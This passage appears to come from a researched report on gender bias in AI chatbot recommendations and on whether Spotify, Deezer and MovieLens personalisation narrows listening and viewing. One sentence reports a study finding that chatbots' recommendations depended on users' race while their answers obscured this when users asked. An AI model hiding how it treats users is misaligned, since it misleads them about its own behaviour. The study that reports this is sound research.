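Researchers could copy the search test directly, comparing results for "strategy games" with those for "strategy games for women" and "strategy games for men". To test recommendations, they could borrow from audits of YouTube. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) trained automated accounts by having them watch videos of one political leaning, then recorded what the site recommended. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) used each account only once, so that earlier activity could not affect later results. For games, the test could work as follows:

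1. Survey players to find pairs of games that are similar in play, price and popularity but have different audiences, such as two farming games whose players are 90% and 50% women.
2. Open new accounts with the same country and language and no friends. Randomly give each account one game from a pair, and run it for the same number of hours.
3. Record the front page, the "More Like This" section and the Personal Calendar on the same days for a week.
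4. Compare accounts that have different games, and also accounts that have the same game, to see how much recommendations vary anyway.

The number of accounts needed would depend largely on the choice of games. If the share of shooters among the recommendations followed the earlier table, researchers would need nearly 6,000 recommendations in each group, or about 300 accounts with 20 recommendations each, to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 38% to 35%. Detecting the fall from 38% to 26% would take only about 12 accounts per group. Both numbers are minimums because the calculation assumes that recommendations are independent, but accounts with the same game will tend to get similar lists.

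A difference between the groups would show that the purchase affected the recommendations, but not that the store had exaggerated anything. To test for exaggeration, researchers would need to know what the game's real owners play, which they could learn from public player libraries. If shooters made up 20% of the owners' other games but only 5% of the recommendations, the store would be narrowing their choices.

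Automated accounts have no tastes, so they can't show whether women get worse recommendations than men. Researchers could instead ask volunteers to state their gender, share their libraries and rate the games Steam recommends to them, then compare the ratings of women and men with similar libraries and playing times.

If a store asks for gender when people sign up, researchers could change that answer, as in the test suggested for podcast accounts. With a chatbot, they could change only the gender the user mentions when asking for a game, as others have done with songs and films.

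## Chatbots that recommend songs and films

A chatbot can recommend songs and films without a table of what people have played. It runs on a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. If someone writes that they loved *The Matrix* and wants another film, the model continues with titles that tend to follow such remarks in reviews, lists and forum posts. *Large Language Models for Generative Recommendation* (2023) explains that this works for new users because ordinary language can describe both tastes and items. According to *Cold-Start Recommendation towards the Era of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025), some systems first look up candidate titles or the user's past choices and add them to the prompt, the text the model receives.

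Every word in a prompt can change which titles a chatbot recommends. If people write about romances more often near the word "girl" than elsewhere, a model trained on their writing will tend to rank romances higher for a user who says she is a girl. That word is the only clue to her taste if she says nothing else, but one of many if she also lists 30 favourite films. Pronouns and voices can also reveal a user's gender when it isn't stated.

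### The cold-start study

Andre, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting*, tested what models recommend when given only one fact about a user. They gave each model a catalogue of 500 items and asked it to choose and rank 20 for the user. The prompt described the user in a word or two, such as "a girl", or not at all. The paper does not include the prompt's full wording.

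The film catalogue contained highly rated films, the music catalogue contained 100 critically acclaimed songs from each decade from the 1970s to the 2010s, and a third catalogue listed universities. The researchers tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. They ran each test five times because a model can answer the same prompt differently.

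For Gemma 3 4B, they counted the action films in the recommendations.

| Description of the user | Action films | Equivalent in a list of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0% | 7.0 |
| A boy | 40.5% | 8.1 |
| A male | 32.0% | 6.4 |
| A female | 18.0% | 3.6 |
| A girl | 14.8% | 3.0 |

The fall for girls and women is large, but the rise for boys is only about one film per list. "A male" got slightly fewer action films than a user with no description. Five lists of 20 have only 100 places, so chance could easily explain differences as small as these last two.

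The list for a user with no description was close to the lists for males. Action films made up an average of 36% of the lists for the two male descriptions and 16% for the two female ones, so a list halfway between them would have had 26%. A woman who doesn't state her gender would therefore get roughly what the model recommends to men.

The study cannot show whether either list suits women or exaggerates a real difference in taste, because it had no real users. In the German film surveys, women liked action films less than men did, so a difference in this direction is not necessarily a mistake.

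### Comparing lists by overlap

Andre and colleagues also compared whole lists, using the overlap measure that Raj and Ekstrand applied to searches for toys. They subtracted the overlap from 1 to get divergence, a measure of how much the lists differ.

Suppose a chatbot recommends ten films to an undescribed user, ten to a girl and ten to a boy.

| User | Action | Drama | Comedy | Romance | Films shared with the undescribed user |
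|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undescribed | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Girl | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Boy | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The girl's list and the undescribed user's list share six of the 14 different films they contain. Their overlap is 6 ÷ 14, or 0.43, and their divergence is 0.57. The boy's list has the same scores, although the chatbot gave him eight action films and her one. Overlap measures how much a list changed but not in what direction, so the counts of action films are better evidence of stereotyping.

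Gemma 3 4B's average divergence across all the descriptions, which included nationality and religion as well as gender, was 0.55 for films and 0.27 for songs. This is equivalent to a described user's list sharing about 12 of 20 films and 17 of 20 songs with the list for a user with no description. Some of this divergence may be random. Comparing two lists for users with no description would show how much.

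The 4-billion-parameter Gemma had the lowest divergence of the three sizes for both films and songs, so larger models were not consistently less sensitive to the descriptions. The smallest Gemma often failed to follow the instructions, which probably raised its score. The largest Gemma's recommendations seemed to change more with the descriptions. Llama's scores are less reliable because it sometimes repeated the same song.

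The researchers then told Gemma 3 12B that the user was a fan of action films. Divergence fell for many descriptions, especially clearly for "girl", which had started high. They chart this result without printing the values. They did not repeat the count of action films, so it is unknown how far the gap between 35.0% and 14.8% would close.

Some of the fall occurs because lists drawn from a single genre overlap more by chance. If 100 of the 500 films were action films, two random lists of 20 action films would share four titles on average, while two random lists of 20 from the whole catalogue would share fewer than one. Even so, the result is encouraging for a girl who likes action films, because her stated taste seems to have outweighed much of the stereotype.

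### Tests that named a favourite artist or director

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced the method of comparing lists with and without a stated trait in *Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?* Their prompts began "I am a fan of" and named one of 500 singers or 500 directors, and other versions added a trait, as in "I am a female fan of". They asked the version of ChatGPT available at the time for 20 titles. In *FairEval*, Sah, Lian and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash for 25 titles, using 1,000 singers and 1,000 directors.

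Both teams also added the user's body type, which has no obvious connection to taste in films or music. The table gives the lowest and highest average overlap with the original list.

| Model | Items | Overlap after adding gender | Overlap after adding body type |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Songs | 0.76–0.78 | 0.80 |
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Films | 0.46–0.55 | 0.53–0.54 |
| ChatGPT-4o | Songs | 0.71–0.75 | 0.77–0.79 |
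| ChatGPT-4o | Films | 0.46–0.51 | 0.53–0.54 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Songs | 0.54–0.58 | 0.56–0.57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Films | 0.34–0.38 | 0.33–0.37 |

Much of the change seems to come from adding any description at all. With ChatGPT-4o, gender changed the lists a little more than body type did. With Gemini, gender made almost no extra difference, even though Gemini's lists changed the most overall.

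Both teams measure unfairness mainly by the gap between the highest and lowest overlap for a trait. For gender in ChatGPT-4o's film lists, that gap is about 0.05. But the gap would be zero for the girl and the boy in the ten-film example, because their lists changed by the same amount in opposite directions. *CFaiRLLM* (2024) raises another objection: a changed list is not unfair in itself, and researchers should judge it against what the user actually likes.

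### Taste profiles and voices

A language model can also turn a listening history into a written description of the listener's taste, which the listener can read and correct. Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025), in *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, tested such profiles on 64 staff of the streaming service Deezer. Three models each wrote four profiles per person, based on 15 songs they had played often over periods from 30 days to a year. The prompt did not mention gender. Participants rated how well each profile matched their taste on a scale from 1 to 7, with five profiles of other people mixed in with their own.

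Women rated their own profiles, relative to other people's, slightly lower than men did. The difference was 0.16 standard deviations for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.15 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.07 for Llama 3.2. With 23 women and 40 men, the margin of error is roughly half a standard deviation, so the study is too small to show whether the models describe women's taste less well. Genre had a clearer effect, as profiles based on more rap got lower ratings with all three models, even after the researchers allowed for people's usual listening.

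Sguerra and colleagues also used the profiles to recommend songs, but did not compare the results for women and men. People's ratings of a profile were only weakly related to how well it worked for recommendation, so even a confirmed gender gap in the ratings would not show that women got worse recommendations.

A spoken request often reveals the speaker's gender, which a typed request can leave out. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *VIBE*, played recordings of 48 male and 43 female actors saying the same neutral sentences, and asked 12 audio models to suggest three hobbies for each speaker. The researchers measured the difference between the suggestions for women and men as the percentage of one group's suggestions that would have to change to match the other's.

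All 12 models gave women and men significantly different suggestions. Scores averaged 14 and ranged from 2, for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, to 46, for DeSTA. A score of 46 means that the two groups' results overlap by 54%, although Lin and colleagues describe them as barely overlapping. DeSTA suggested cooking and yoga more often to women, and hiking, martial arts and playing an instrument more often to men.

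The prompt instructed the models to use the "implicit context from the audio", and the sentences contained no hint of anyone's hobbies. This strongly encouraged the models to guess from the voice. A spoken request for "something like Radiohead" would give a model better information and might reduce the effect, as stating a taste did in the cold-start study.

### Musical instruments and gender

Farsi, Bali and colleagues (2026), in *Symphony of Bias*, tested how models associate instruments with gender, without asking for recommendations. They described someone playing one of 22 instruments, without giving the person's gender, and asked ten models how likely the person was to be male, female or non-binary. Some models received a picture or the sound of the instrument instead of its name.

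The models rated each gender in words from "very low" to "very high". The researchers converted these ratings to numbers from 1 to 5 and divided each number by the total for the three genders. If a model rates a harpist 4 for female, 3 for male and 3 for non-binary, the harp leans towards women by 4/10 − 3/10 = 0.1. On average, the harp leaned towards women by 0.146 and the drums leaned towards men by 0.072.

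About 92% of the results matched human stereotypes, but even a lean of 0.001 counted as a match. For the harp, Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned by only 0.002, compared with 0.219 for Claude 3 Haiku. Asking models to reason before answering reduced the leans, but 91% of results still matched.

These associations run in the opposite direction from a recommendation. A model might predict that most harpists are women and still never suggest harp music to a woman, because few people of either gender ask for it. A good result on one kind of test also doesn't guarantee one on another. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a related model, had the second-highest score for gendered hobby suggestions.

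### Which models researchers have tested

| Study | What the models produced | Models | Compares recommendations by gender? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andre and colleagues | Lists of films, songs and universities | Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 | Yes |
| Sah and colleagues | Lists of films and songs | ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Yes |
| Sguerra and colleagues | Descriptions of musical taste | Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.2 | No, only ratings of the descriptions |
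| Lin and colleagues | Suggested hobbies | 12 audio models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Yes, but not songs or films |
| Farsi and colleagues | Guesses at a player's gender | Ten models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku | No, only associations |

None of these studies used the leading models of late 2026 or a streaming service's own assistant. It is unclear whether anyone else has tested those for gender bias. A streaming service's assistant could draw on the user's history, so results for users without a known history may not apply to it.

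Users cannot find out whether a chatbot's recommendations depend on their identity by asking it. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) found in *Stereotype or Personalization?* that several popular chatbots' recommendations depended on the user's race, but that their answers obscured this when users asked. The researchers did not test gender.

### Instructions to be fair

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to be biased. Andre and colleagues suggested this but did not test it. Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026), in *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, tested three such instructions on job and news recommendations, using Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each prompt included ten items from a real person's history and referred to the person as "this user", "her", "him" or "them".

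The table shows the gap between the pronouns whose lists overlapped most and least with the "this user" list, where a smaller gap is better.

| Instruction | Gemma, jobs | Llama, jobs | Mistral, jobs | Gemma, news | Llama, news | Mistral, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.061 | 0.077 | 0.106 | 0.223 | 0.138 | 0.035 |
| Act as an unbiased recommender | 0.167 | 0.158 | 0.158 | 0.265 | 0.125 | 0.082 |
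| Reflect on possible biases | 0.173 | 0.121 | 0.129 | 0.134 | 0.068 | 0.035 |
| Reflect, and avoid gender bias | 0.180 | 0.027 | 0.080 | 0.195 | 0.091 | 0.083 |

Rotar and colleagues conclude that the instructions generally help and report an improvement of up to 74%, but that figure is for age. For gender, on this measure, the instructions widened the gap in ten of the 18 cases, narrowed it in seven and left it unchanged in one. Naming gender explicitly cut Llama's gap for jobs by about two thirds but tripled Gemma's.

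Some improvements also had drawbacks. Asking Llama to reflect on possible biases halved its gap for news, but lowered the score for how well its recommendations matched what people had read from 0.61 to 0.46. With the instruction that named gender, prompts containing "her" produced more news about women's achievements and women's sport. A music chatbot with the same instruction might recommend more women artists to women without changing men's recommendations. That would help women artists a little, but strengthen the link between their music and female listeners.

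Changing the training data has not been a reliable fix either. In an experiment reported in *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* (2026), researchers balanced women and men in the data used to adapt a language model for recommendation. Accuracy fell, and none of the gender measures improved. The gap between women and men in how often the top ten included a correct item grew from 0.45 to 1.21 percentage points, even though the test prompts did not mention gender.

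### Using gender when nothing else is known

A defender of these chatbots could argue that even a weak clue helps, as in the earlier true crime example, where knowing a new podcast listener's gender improved the guess. *Cold-start Problems in Recommendation Systems via Contextual-bandit Algorithms* (2014) lists gender, age and occupation as the details that recommenders most often used for new users.

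There is little direct evidence that knowing a user's gender helps a chatbot recommend songs or films. In *Towards Next-Generation Recommender Systems* (2025), models given demographic descriptions made more accurate recommendations for women than for men, which the researchers attribute to women's steadier preferences for certain genres. This does not show that the gender information improved accuracy. Testing that would require comparing recommendations for the same people with and without it.

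*Stairway to Fairness* (2025) found that adding gender and other personal details to prompts generally had little effect on accuracy, except for one model, Ministral-8B, on Last.fm data. Gender may add little in such tests because the prompt can also list the artists a person has played and how often, as in an example printed in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026). The case for using gender is strongest for a user with no such history.

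A trial with new users of a film service could test whether knowing someone's gender improves recommendations, and whether knowing one film they enjoyed improves them more. The service would ask everyone for both, then randomly assign them to recommendations based on gender alone, the film alone or neither. It would track which films people finished and how they rated them, at first and after a few months, in case early recommendations had narrowed their choices.

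The service would need to check how using gender affects different users, as well as the average effect. Suppose it raises satisfaction by 0.5 points out of 10 for 80% of women, but lowers it by 1.5 points for the 20% whose tastes differ most from the stereotype. Women's average satisfaction rises by only 0.1 points, and one woman in five is noticeably worse off. If recommendations based on one favourite film satisfied both groups better, the chatbot could ask new users for a film they liked and ignore their gender.

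## Whether personalisation narrows listening: Spotify and Deezer

Recommendations that closely match a listener's taste may also keep them from exploring beyond it. Testing this means comparing what people play with what they would have played without the recommendations, and researchers have done this in several ways. The strongest evidence from a music service is a randomised trial on Spotify, although it was about podcasts.

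### The podcast trial

For two weeks from 18 April 2019, Spotify showed 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries a row of ten recommendations called "Podcasts to Try", near the top of the app's home page. None of these subscribers had played or followed a podcast on Spotify before. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), four of whom worked at Spotify, report the results in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*.

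The control group saw the ten podcasts most popular with users of their own gender, age group and country. For example, all women in the control group in Chile aged 25 to 29 got the same list. For the other group, a neural network chose ten podcasts for each person, using the music they played and their demographic details. The trial compared individual recommendations with demographic ones, and had no group without recommendations.

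The lists did not change during the two weeks, and the row disappeared once someone had played or followed a podcast. The trial therefore couldn't show what happens when a system keeps learning from the choices it has influenced.

Personalisation increased the number of people who played at least one podcast by 36% compared with the control group, and the average number of podcasts played by 29%. All of the increase came from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast. Holtz and colleagues estimate that those who would have listened anyway played slightly fewer.

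### Entropy for two listeners

The researchers measured individual diversity with entropy, using Spotify's 13 podcast categories:

entropy = −(share of 1st category × ln of that share + share of 2nd category × ln of that share + …)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose Ana plays two comedy podcasts, one about news and one about sport, while Ben plays three true crime podcasts and one comedy.

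| Listener | Shares | Calculation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50%, 25%, 25% | 0.35 + 0.35 + 0.35 | 1.04 |
| Ben | 75%, 25% | 0.22 + 0.35 | 0.56 |

Someone who plays only one category scores 0. But a podcast can have several category tags, and Holtz and colleagues divided each play equally among them. Someone who played only "World's Best Parents", one of their examples, would score 1.39 because it has four tags, and would appear to have more varied listening than Ana.

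For aggregate diversity, the researchers treated each listener's category shares as a vector and compared it with the average listener's:

intragroup diversity = average of (1 − cosine)²

If Ana and Ben both split their listening time equally between comedy and news, each matches their average and intragroup diversity is 0. If Ana then plays only comedy and Ben only news, the average stays the same, but each person's cosine similarity to it falls to 0.71. Intragroup diversity rises to 0.09, while each person's entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.

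### Narrower choices, but more listeners

The trial had a similar result. The table covers only people who played a podcast. The Gini index here measures how unevenly plays were spread over the top 1,000 podcasts, so a lower value means plays were less concentrated on hits.

| Measure | Demographic list | Personalised list | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.62 | 0.55 | −11.5% |
| Intragroup diversity | 0.710 | 0.753 | +6.0% |
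| Gini index | 0.692 | 0.642 | −7.2% |

Each person's choices were less varied but differed more from other people's. The study's table seems to swap the two groups' entropy values, so this description follows its text. The exact figures for intragroup diversity are doubtful, because with 13 categories the published formula cannot give a result above about 0.52. But the Gini index supports the same conclusion, since more of the listening went to less popular podcasts.

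The fall in entropy is harder to interpret. About 27% of the podcast listeners in the personalised group would not have played a podcast with the other list, so the listeners in the two groups are different kinds of people. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened with either list, and again found a fall of 0.07. But they could identify them only roughly, from age, gender and how long they had held an account. These people also played slightly fewer podcasts with the personalised list, which left less room for variety.

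Across everyone in the trial, average entropy was 21% higher with individual recommendations than with a demographic top ten. A person who plays no podcasts scores 0, so the 36% increase in listeners outweighed the 11.5% fall in entropy among those who listened (1.36 × 0.885 = 1.20). The trial is good evidence that individual recommendations led to narrower podcast listening than the top ten did. It doesn't show that they made anyone's listening narrower than before, since nobody in the trial had previously played podcasts on Spotify.

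The effect was largest on the home page, where entropy was 17.7% lower with personalisation. Entropy was also 3.3% lower for podcasts that people started elsewhere in the app. Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations may change what people look for on their own. A simpler possibility is that some people found a podcast on the home page and later returned to it through search or their library.

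The differences shrank quickly after the trial, and some disappeared. Two weeks of recommendations evidently did not create strong habits. But Spotify removed the row for a while and then, in late May, gave everyone the personalised version, so data from then on cannot show how long a difference would have lasted.

### How similar a listener's songs are

Thirteen categories are too few to describe musical taste. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) instead represented each song as a vector that a Spotify model had learned from more than 850 million playlists. The model learned to predict a song from the songs around it in a playlist, so songs that often appear together have similar vectors.

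The researchers averaged the vectors of everything a person had played, then measured how close each song was to that average:

similarity score = average cosine between each song and the listener's average

A song counts once for each play, and a higher score means narrower listening. Suppose Ana and Ben each play two songs equally often, and each vector has two numbers.

| Listener | Songs | Average | Similarity score |
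|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.95 |
| Ben | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 |

Anderson and colleagues point out that entropy calculated over songs would be the same for someone who plays two Beatles songs as for someone who plays a funk song and a Gregorian chant.

Each listener in July 2019 received one score for organic streams and another for programmed streams. Organic listening included searches, people's own collections and playlists made by other users. Programmed listening included personalised playlists and automatic radio, but also playlists curated by Spotify. For the vast majority of users, programmed listening was narrower.

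This doesn't isolate the effect of algorithms. A playlist of 1980s hits is narrow because of its theme, whether a person or an algorithm chooses the songs. The researchers also point out that people may turn to recommendations when they want more of the same, and search for music themselves when they want a change.

Some of the gap may also come from how the score is calculated, because each song pulls the average towards itself. A history of one song always scores 1. If someone's full history scores 0.50, ten songs picked from it at random would score about 0.57. Anyone who played only a few programmed songs could therefore seem to have narrower recommendations than they really had.

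### Changes over a year

Anderson and colleagues also compared people's variety scores in July 2018 and July 2019. The scores were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.56 between the two years. People whose listening had become more varied played more from their own playlists, and less from programmed sources, than people whose listening had narrowed.

The researchers conclude that people's listening becomes more varied because they move away from recommendations. But their chart compares the sources of the two groups' streams only for July 2019, so the people whose listening became more varied may have been using fewer recommendations all along.

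Even a measured shift would not show what caused what, because people chose how much to use recommendations. Someone who starts going to concerts might search for more kinds of music and need automatic playlists less. An experiment would avoid this problem by randomly assigning some people to receive fewer recommendations.

Among people who listened about equally often, those with the most varied taste were also up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave Spotify within a year. Free users with varied taste were up to 35 points more likely to become subscribers. Enthusiasm for music could explain both patterns. If so, adding variety to recommendations might not make users more likely to stay.

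The study included one experiment, on 540,000 free users who played Spotify's decade-themed playlists. Choosing songs close to a listener's taste, instead of the most popular ones, increased plays by 25.7% for people with narrow listening and by 10.0% for those with varied listening. This suggests that a company seeking more plays would gain most by closely matching songs to the taste of people whose listening is already narrow. The experiment didn't measure whether anyone's taste narrowed.

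### Different kinds of listeners on Deezer

Spotify's category of programmed listening includes both music chosen by editors and music chosen by algorithms. In *Follow the guides*, Villermet, Poiroux and colleagues (2021) separated the two, using every play of at least 30 seconds by 8,639 French Deezer subscribers in 2019. They sorted the subscribers into four groups by how they accessed their music.

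The first three percentage columns below describe a typical member of each group. The next column shows variety as the number of different songs per 100 plays, averaged over the hours of the day. The last column shows the share of plays that went to the 73 most popular artists, who accounted for a quarter of all plays in the data.

| Group | People | Self-chosen | Algorithmic | Editorial | Different songs per 100 plays | Top 73 artists |
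|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 989 | 36% | 58% | 6% | 39 | 17% |
| Editorial | 655 | 55% | 7% | 38% | 41 | 29% |
| Organic | 1,614 | 70% | 23% | 7% | 38 | 22% |
| Very organic | 5,381 | 94% | 2% | 4% | 28 | 29% |

On Deezer, the people who chose almost everything themselves repeated songs the most. This is compatible with the Spotify study, because the Deezer study measures how rarely people repeat songs, while the Spotify study measures how much the songs differ in style. Someone who plays 100 techno tracks once each has the highest possible variety on Deezer's measure but would look very narrow on Spotify's. Recommendations could easily reduce repetition while keeping people closer to one style.

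Algorithms and editors also led people to different artists. Algorithmic recommendations accounted for 9% of plays for the top 73 artists, but 15% to 18% for less popular ones. Editorial playlists accounted for 8% of plays for the top artists and 5% for the least popular. This pattern broadly held in all four groups. The algorithmic result is the reverse of the popularity bias that several algorithms showed on Last.fm, so a bias found in a laboratory test may not appear in a commercial service.

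Villermet and colleagues prefer the term "filter niches" to "filter bubbles", because the relationship between recommendations and variety depended on the listener. Within each group, people repeated songs most in the kind of listening they did most. Heavy users of algorithmic recommendations, for example, had more variety in their editorial listening than in their algorithmic listening.

These comparisons are still between people who chose different ways of listening, and some may use Deezer's automatic mix because they are already curious. Part of the pattern within groups also arises because anyone who plays a lot of music from one source has more chances to repeat a song.

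The researchers also compared the subscribers with French radio. All four groups heard a more varied selection of songs than most stations played, although two public stations, France Musique and FIP, were more varied than any group. The artists the subscribers heard were about as popular as those on the average station. Someone who used to rely on a hit station could therefore hear more variety even from fairly repetitive streaming.

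### A larger catalogue

Streaming also gives people millions of songs at no extra cost, which could widen their listening regardless of how the service recommends music. In *Changing Their Tune*, Datta, Knox and Bronnenberg (2018) matched each of 448 people who began using Spotify in 2014 or 2015 with a similar person who did not. They tracked what both groups played on every digital platform they used. The table shows how the new users' weekly listening changed relative to the others'.

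| Measure | First two weeks | After 25 weeks or more |
|---|---|---|
| Songs played | +132% | +49% |
| Different artists | +62% | +32% |
| Different genres | +43% | +22% |
| New artists, as a share of artists played | +14 points | +3 points |

People played more music, so they would probably have heard more artists even without changing their habits. But they also spread their plays more evenly across artists. Artist concentration, which is 1 when someone plays a single artist and approaches 0 when plays are spread over many, fell by 0.035 in the long run, from a starting value of 0.20. New users were less likely to replay an artist they had just discovered, but they played their favourite newly discovered songs more than before.

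Most of this widening probably came from Spotify's catalogue and its price rather than from its recommendations. A listener who buys downloads pays for each new song, whereas a Spotify user can try one at no extra charge. Spotify launched Discover Weekly less than two weeks before the data ended, and made its other major improvements to recommendations in the previous three months. Datta and colleagues found much the same results when they left out this last period.

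They acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of free variety from that of personalised recommendations, because Spotify already had some in 2014. Comparing early with late adopters gave almost the same results, which makes it less likely that Spotify users simply differed from non-users. The comparison doesn't rule out that people joined just when they wanted to explore.

A streaming service's large catalogue can widen listening even while personalisation narrows it. Suppose someone hears 20 artists a week from a collection of downloads, and would hear 30 on a streaming service without personalised recommendations, or 26 with them. Datta and colleagues' comparison would show the gain of six from moving to streaming, while a trial within the service would show the loss of four from personalisation.

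*Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) reports that new Spotify users' listening became less alike, after adjusting for the increase in how much music they played.

Whether personalisation narrows listening also depends on what would replace it. *Playing to the Algorithm* (Schnidman, 2026) uses an economic model of the music industry to estimate the effects of two alternatives. With random recommendations, fewer songs would enter the market and listeners would be about 2% worse off. Recommending popular songs without regard to individual taste would concentrate listening on superstars. These are model predictions, but the second fits the podcast trial, where the less personalised list concentrated more listening on hits.

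### Trials of more varied recommendations

A service could test whether varied listening makes people stay by giving randomly chosen users more variety. *Semantic IDs for Music Recommendation* (2025) reports the closest recent test on a music service. For 30 days, half of a group of 10 million Pandora listeners received recommendations from a new model. The new model repeated tracks significantly less, and total listening hours did not fall significantly. More variety didn't seem to drive people away over the month, but it didn't clearly make them listen more either.

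NetEase Cloud Music, a Chinese streaming service, has tested two other systems. *Climber-Pilot* (2026) describes a two-week trial of one of them, a new model that increased the variety of genres and languages people were shown. The increase was over 2% for the most active listeners and smaller for others. These figures cover only the songs people were shown, and listeners may have skipped the less familiar ones.

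The second trial, in *Melo* (2026), gave half of about a million users access to playlists built by a language model. A measure of how many people kept using playlists rose by more than two percentage points in just over five weeks. But these users had gained a new feature, so the rise doesn't show that they wanted more variety.

*ConAlign* (2026) reports a trial on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, in which a change to the recommender raised the number of subjects in which people showed an interest by 0.097% and the number of daily users by 0.069%. Both increases are tiny. For a person with ten interests, the first would amount to about a hundredth of an interest. Both also came from the same change, which may have kept people on the app by showing them better videos rather than by widening their interests.

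*Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes* (2025) reports a ten-day trial with about 400,000 users of a service for cultural activities. Two methods of diversifying recommendations raised the service's own diversity score by 12.1% and 14.6%, but the paper describes a trade-off between diversity and relevance.

A recommender can depart from people's past habits without aiming for variety. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes a Spotify trial that adjusted the home page's mix of music, podcasts and other content to the user's current situation. People streamed for longer than when the mix followed their previous 90 days of listening, and Spotify adopted the system in March 2025. Copying people's history therefore doesn't always hold their attention best, even in the short term.

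These trials may all have been too short to show the main benefit of variety. Samsun Knight imagines a recommender controlling music discovery in 1978 and testing early hip-hop on fans of disco and funk. Few of them like it at first, so the system stops recommending it before they have heard enough to appreciate it. Any service that judges unfamiliar music by a few weeks of plays has the same problem.

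A longer trial would not need many people. If 20% of subscribers normally left within a year, 25,000 or so people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 19%. Pandora's test included 200 times as many people in all. It would be harder to keep two versions of a recommender running for a year while engineers want to improve both.

Listeners can also use Spotify's controls to narrow or widen their own listening. According to PPC Land's *Discover Weekly gains 100 billion streams as Spotify updates Release Radar*, they can limit Release Radar, a personalised playlist of new music, to one genre or to artists they haven't heard before.

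### Variety and music by women

None of the four main studies reports the gender of the artists or podcast hosts people heard. Anderson and colleagues compared male and female listeners and found no practically significant difference in how varied their listening was. The newer trials measure variety by songs, genres, languages or subjects, which are poor substitutes for artist gender.

Suppose women and mixed groups account for 40% of a service's pop plays, 5% of its rap plays and 8% of its metal plays, roughly in line with Spotify's 2020 figures. If a listener who has played only pop starts dividing their plays equally between the three genres, their genre entropy rises from 0 to 1.10, but the share of their plays that goes to women and mixed groups falls from 40% to about 18%. For a listener who has played only metal, the same change raises that share from 8% to about 18%.

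Listening to a wider range of artists could also lower the share of women people hear. Deezer's algorithms led people towards lesser-known artists, and in Chartmetric's data women are scarcer among those artists than among superstars.

Since at least 2020, Spotify has had the data to check whether people who hear more women also hear a wider range of music, and whether that differs between pop fans and metal fans. That year, its researchers published a study of song similarity and another that linked women's share of recommended streams to their share of the streams listeners chose themselves. Combining the two would answer both questions.

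## Whether personalisation narrows film viewing and makes audiences alike

A recommender could reduce the variety of films people see by keeping each viewer within a small range, or by sending everyone to the same titles. The two effects need separate evidence, because a viewer may start watching a wider range of films but add only those that everybody else already watches.

### MovieLens users who took its advice

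*Exploring the filter bubble* (2014) followed MovieLens users over time. Nguyen (2014) summarises the study on the website of GroupLens, the research lab behind MovieLens. The researchers discarded each user's first 15 ratings, which MovieLens collects to learn a new user's taste. They also excluded ratings from the next three months, when people may still have been rating films they saw before joining. They divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten. Users who took recommendations in at least half of their blocks counted as followers, and those who never took any counted as ignorers.

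The researchers measured variety as the average distance between pairs of films in the "tag genome", which scores how well each of more than a thousand tags describes a film. Suppose there were only two tags, "space" and "romance", and someone rated films that scored (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9). The distances between the three pairs are 0.14, 1.13 and 0.99, an average of 0.75. If the last film scored (0.9, 0.3) instead, the average would fall to 0.16.

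The range of films narrowed over time in both groups, but less among users who followed recommendations than among those who ignored them. The summary does not give the size of these changes. Nguyen concludes that narrowing is a natural part of developing preferences and that recommenders can help slow it.

The comparison is valid only if users who followed recommendations would otherwise have behaved like those who ignored them. But users chose whether to follow them, and someone curious about unfamiliar films has more reason to do so than someone who uses the site to log horror films. The curious user might have kept watching a wider range of films even without recommendations.

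Even users who ignored the site's recommendations came to watch a narrower range of films, so a similar decline among a recommender's users doesn't prove that the recommender caused it.

### Beliefs about films people have not seen

A later MovieLens experiment avoided self-selection by randomising films instead of people. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, studied 1,006 users over about six months in 2021. For each user, they took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and sorted them into trios with nearly equal predictions. One film in each trio, chosen at random, could appear in recommendations. Another could appear only in surveys, and the third was a control that appeared in neither. The surveys asked users how they expected to rate films they had not seen, and how certain they were.

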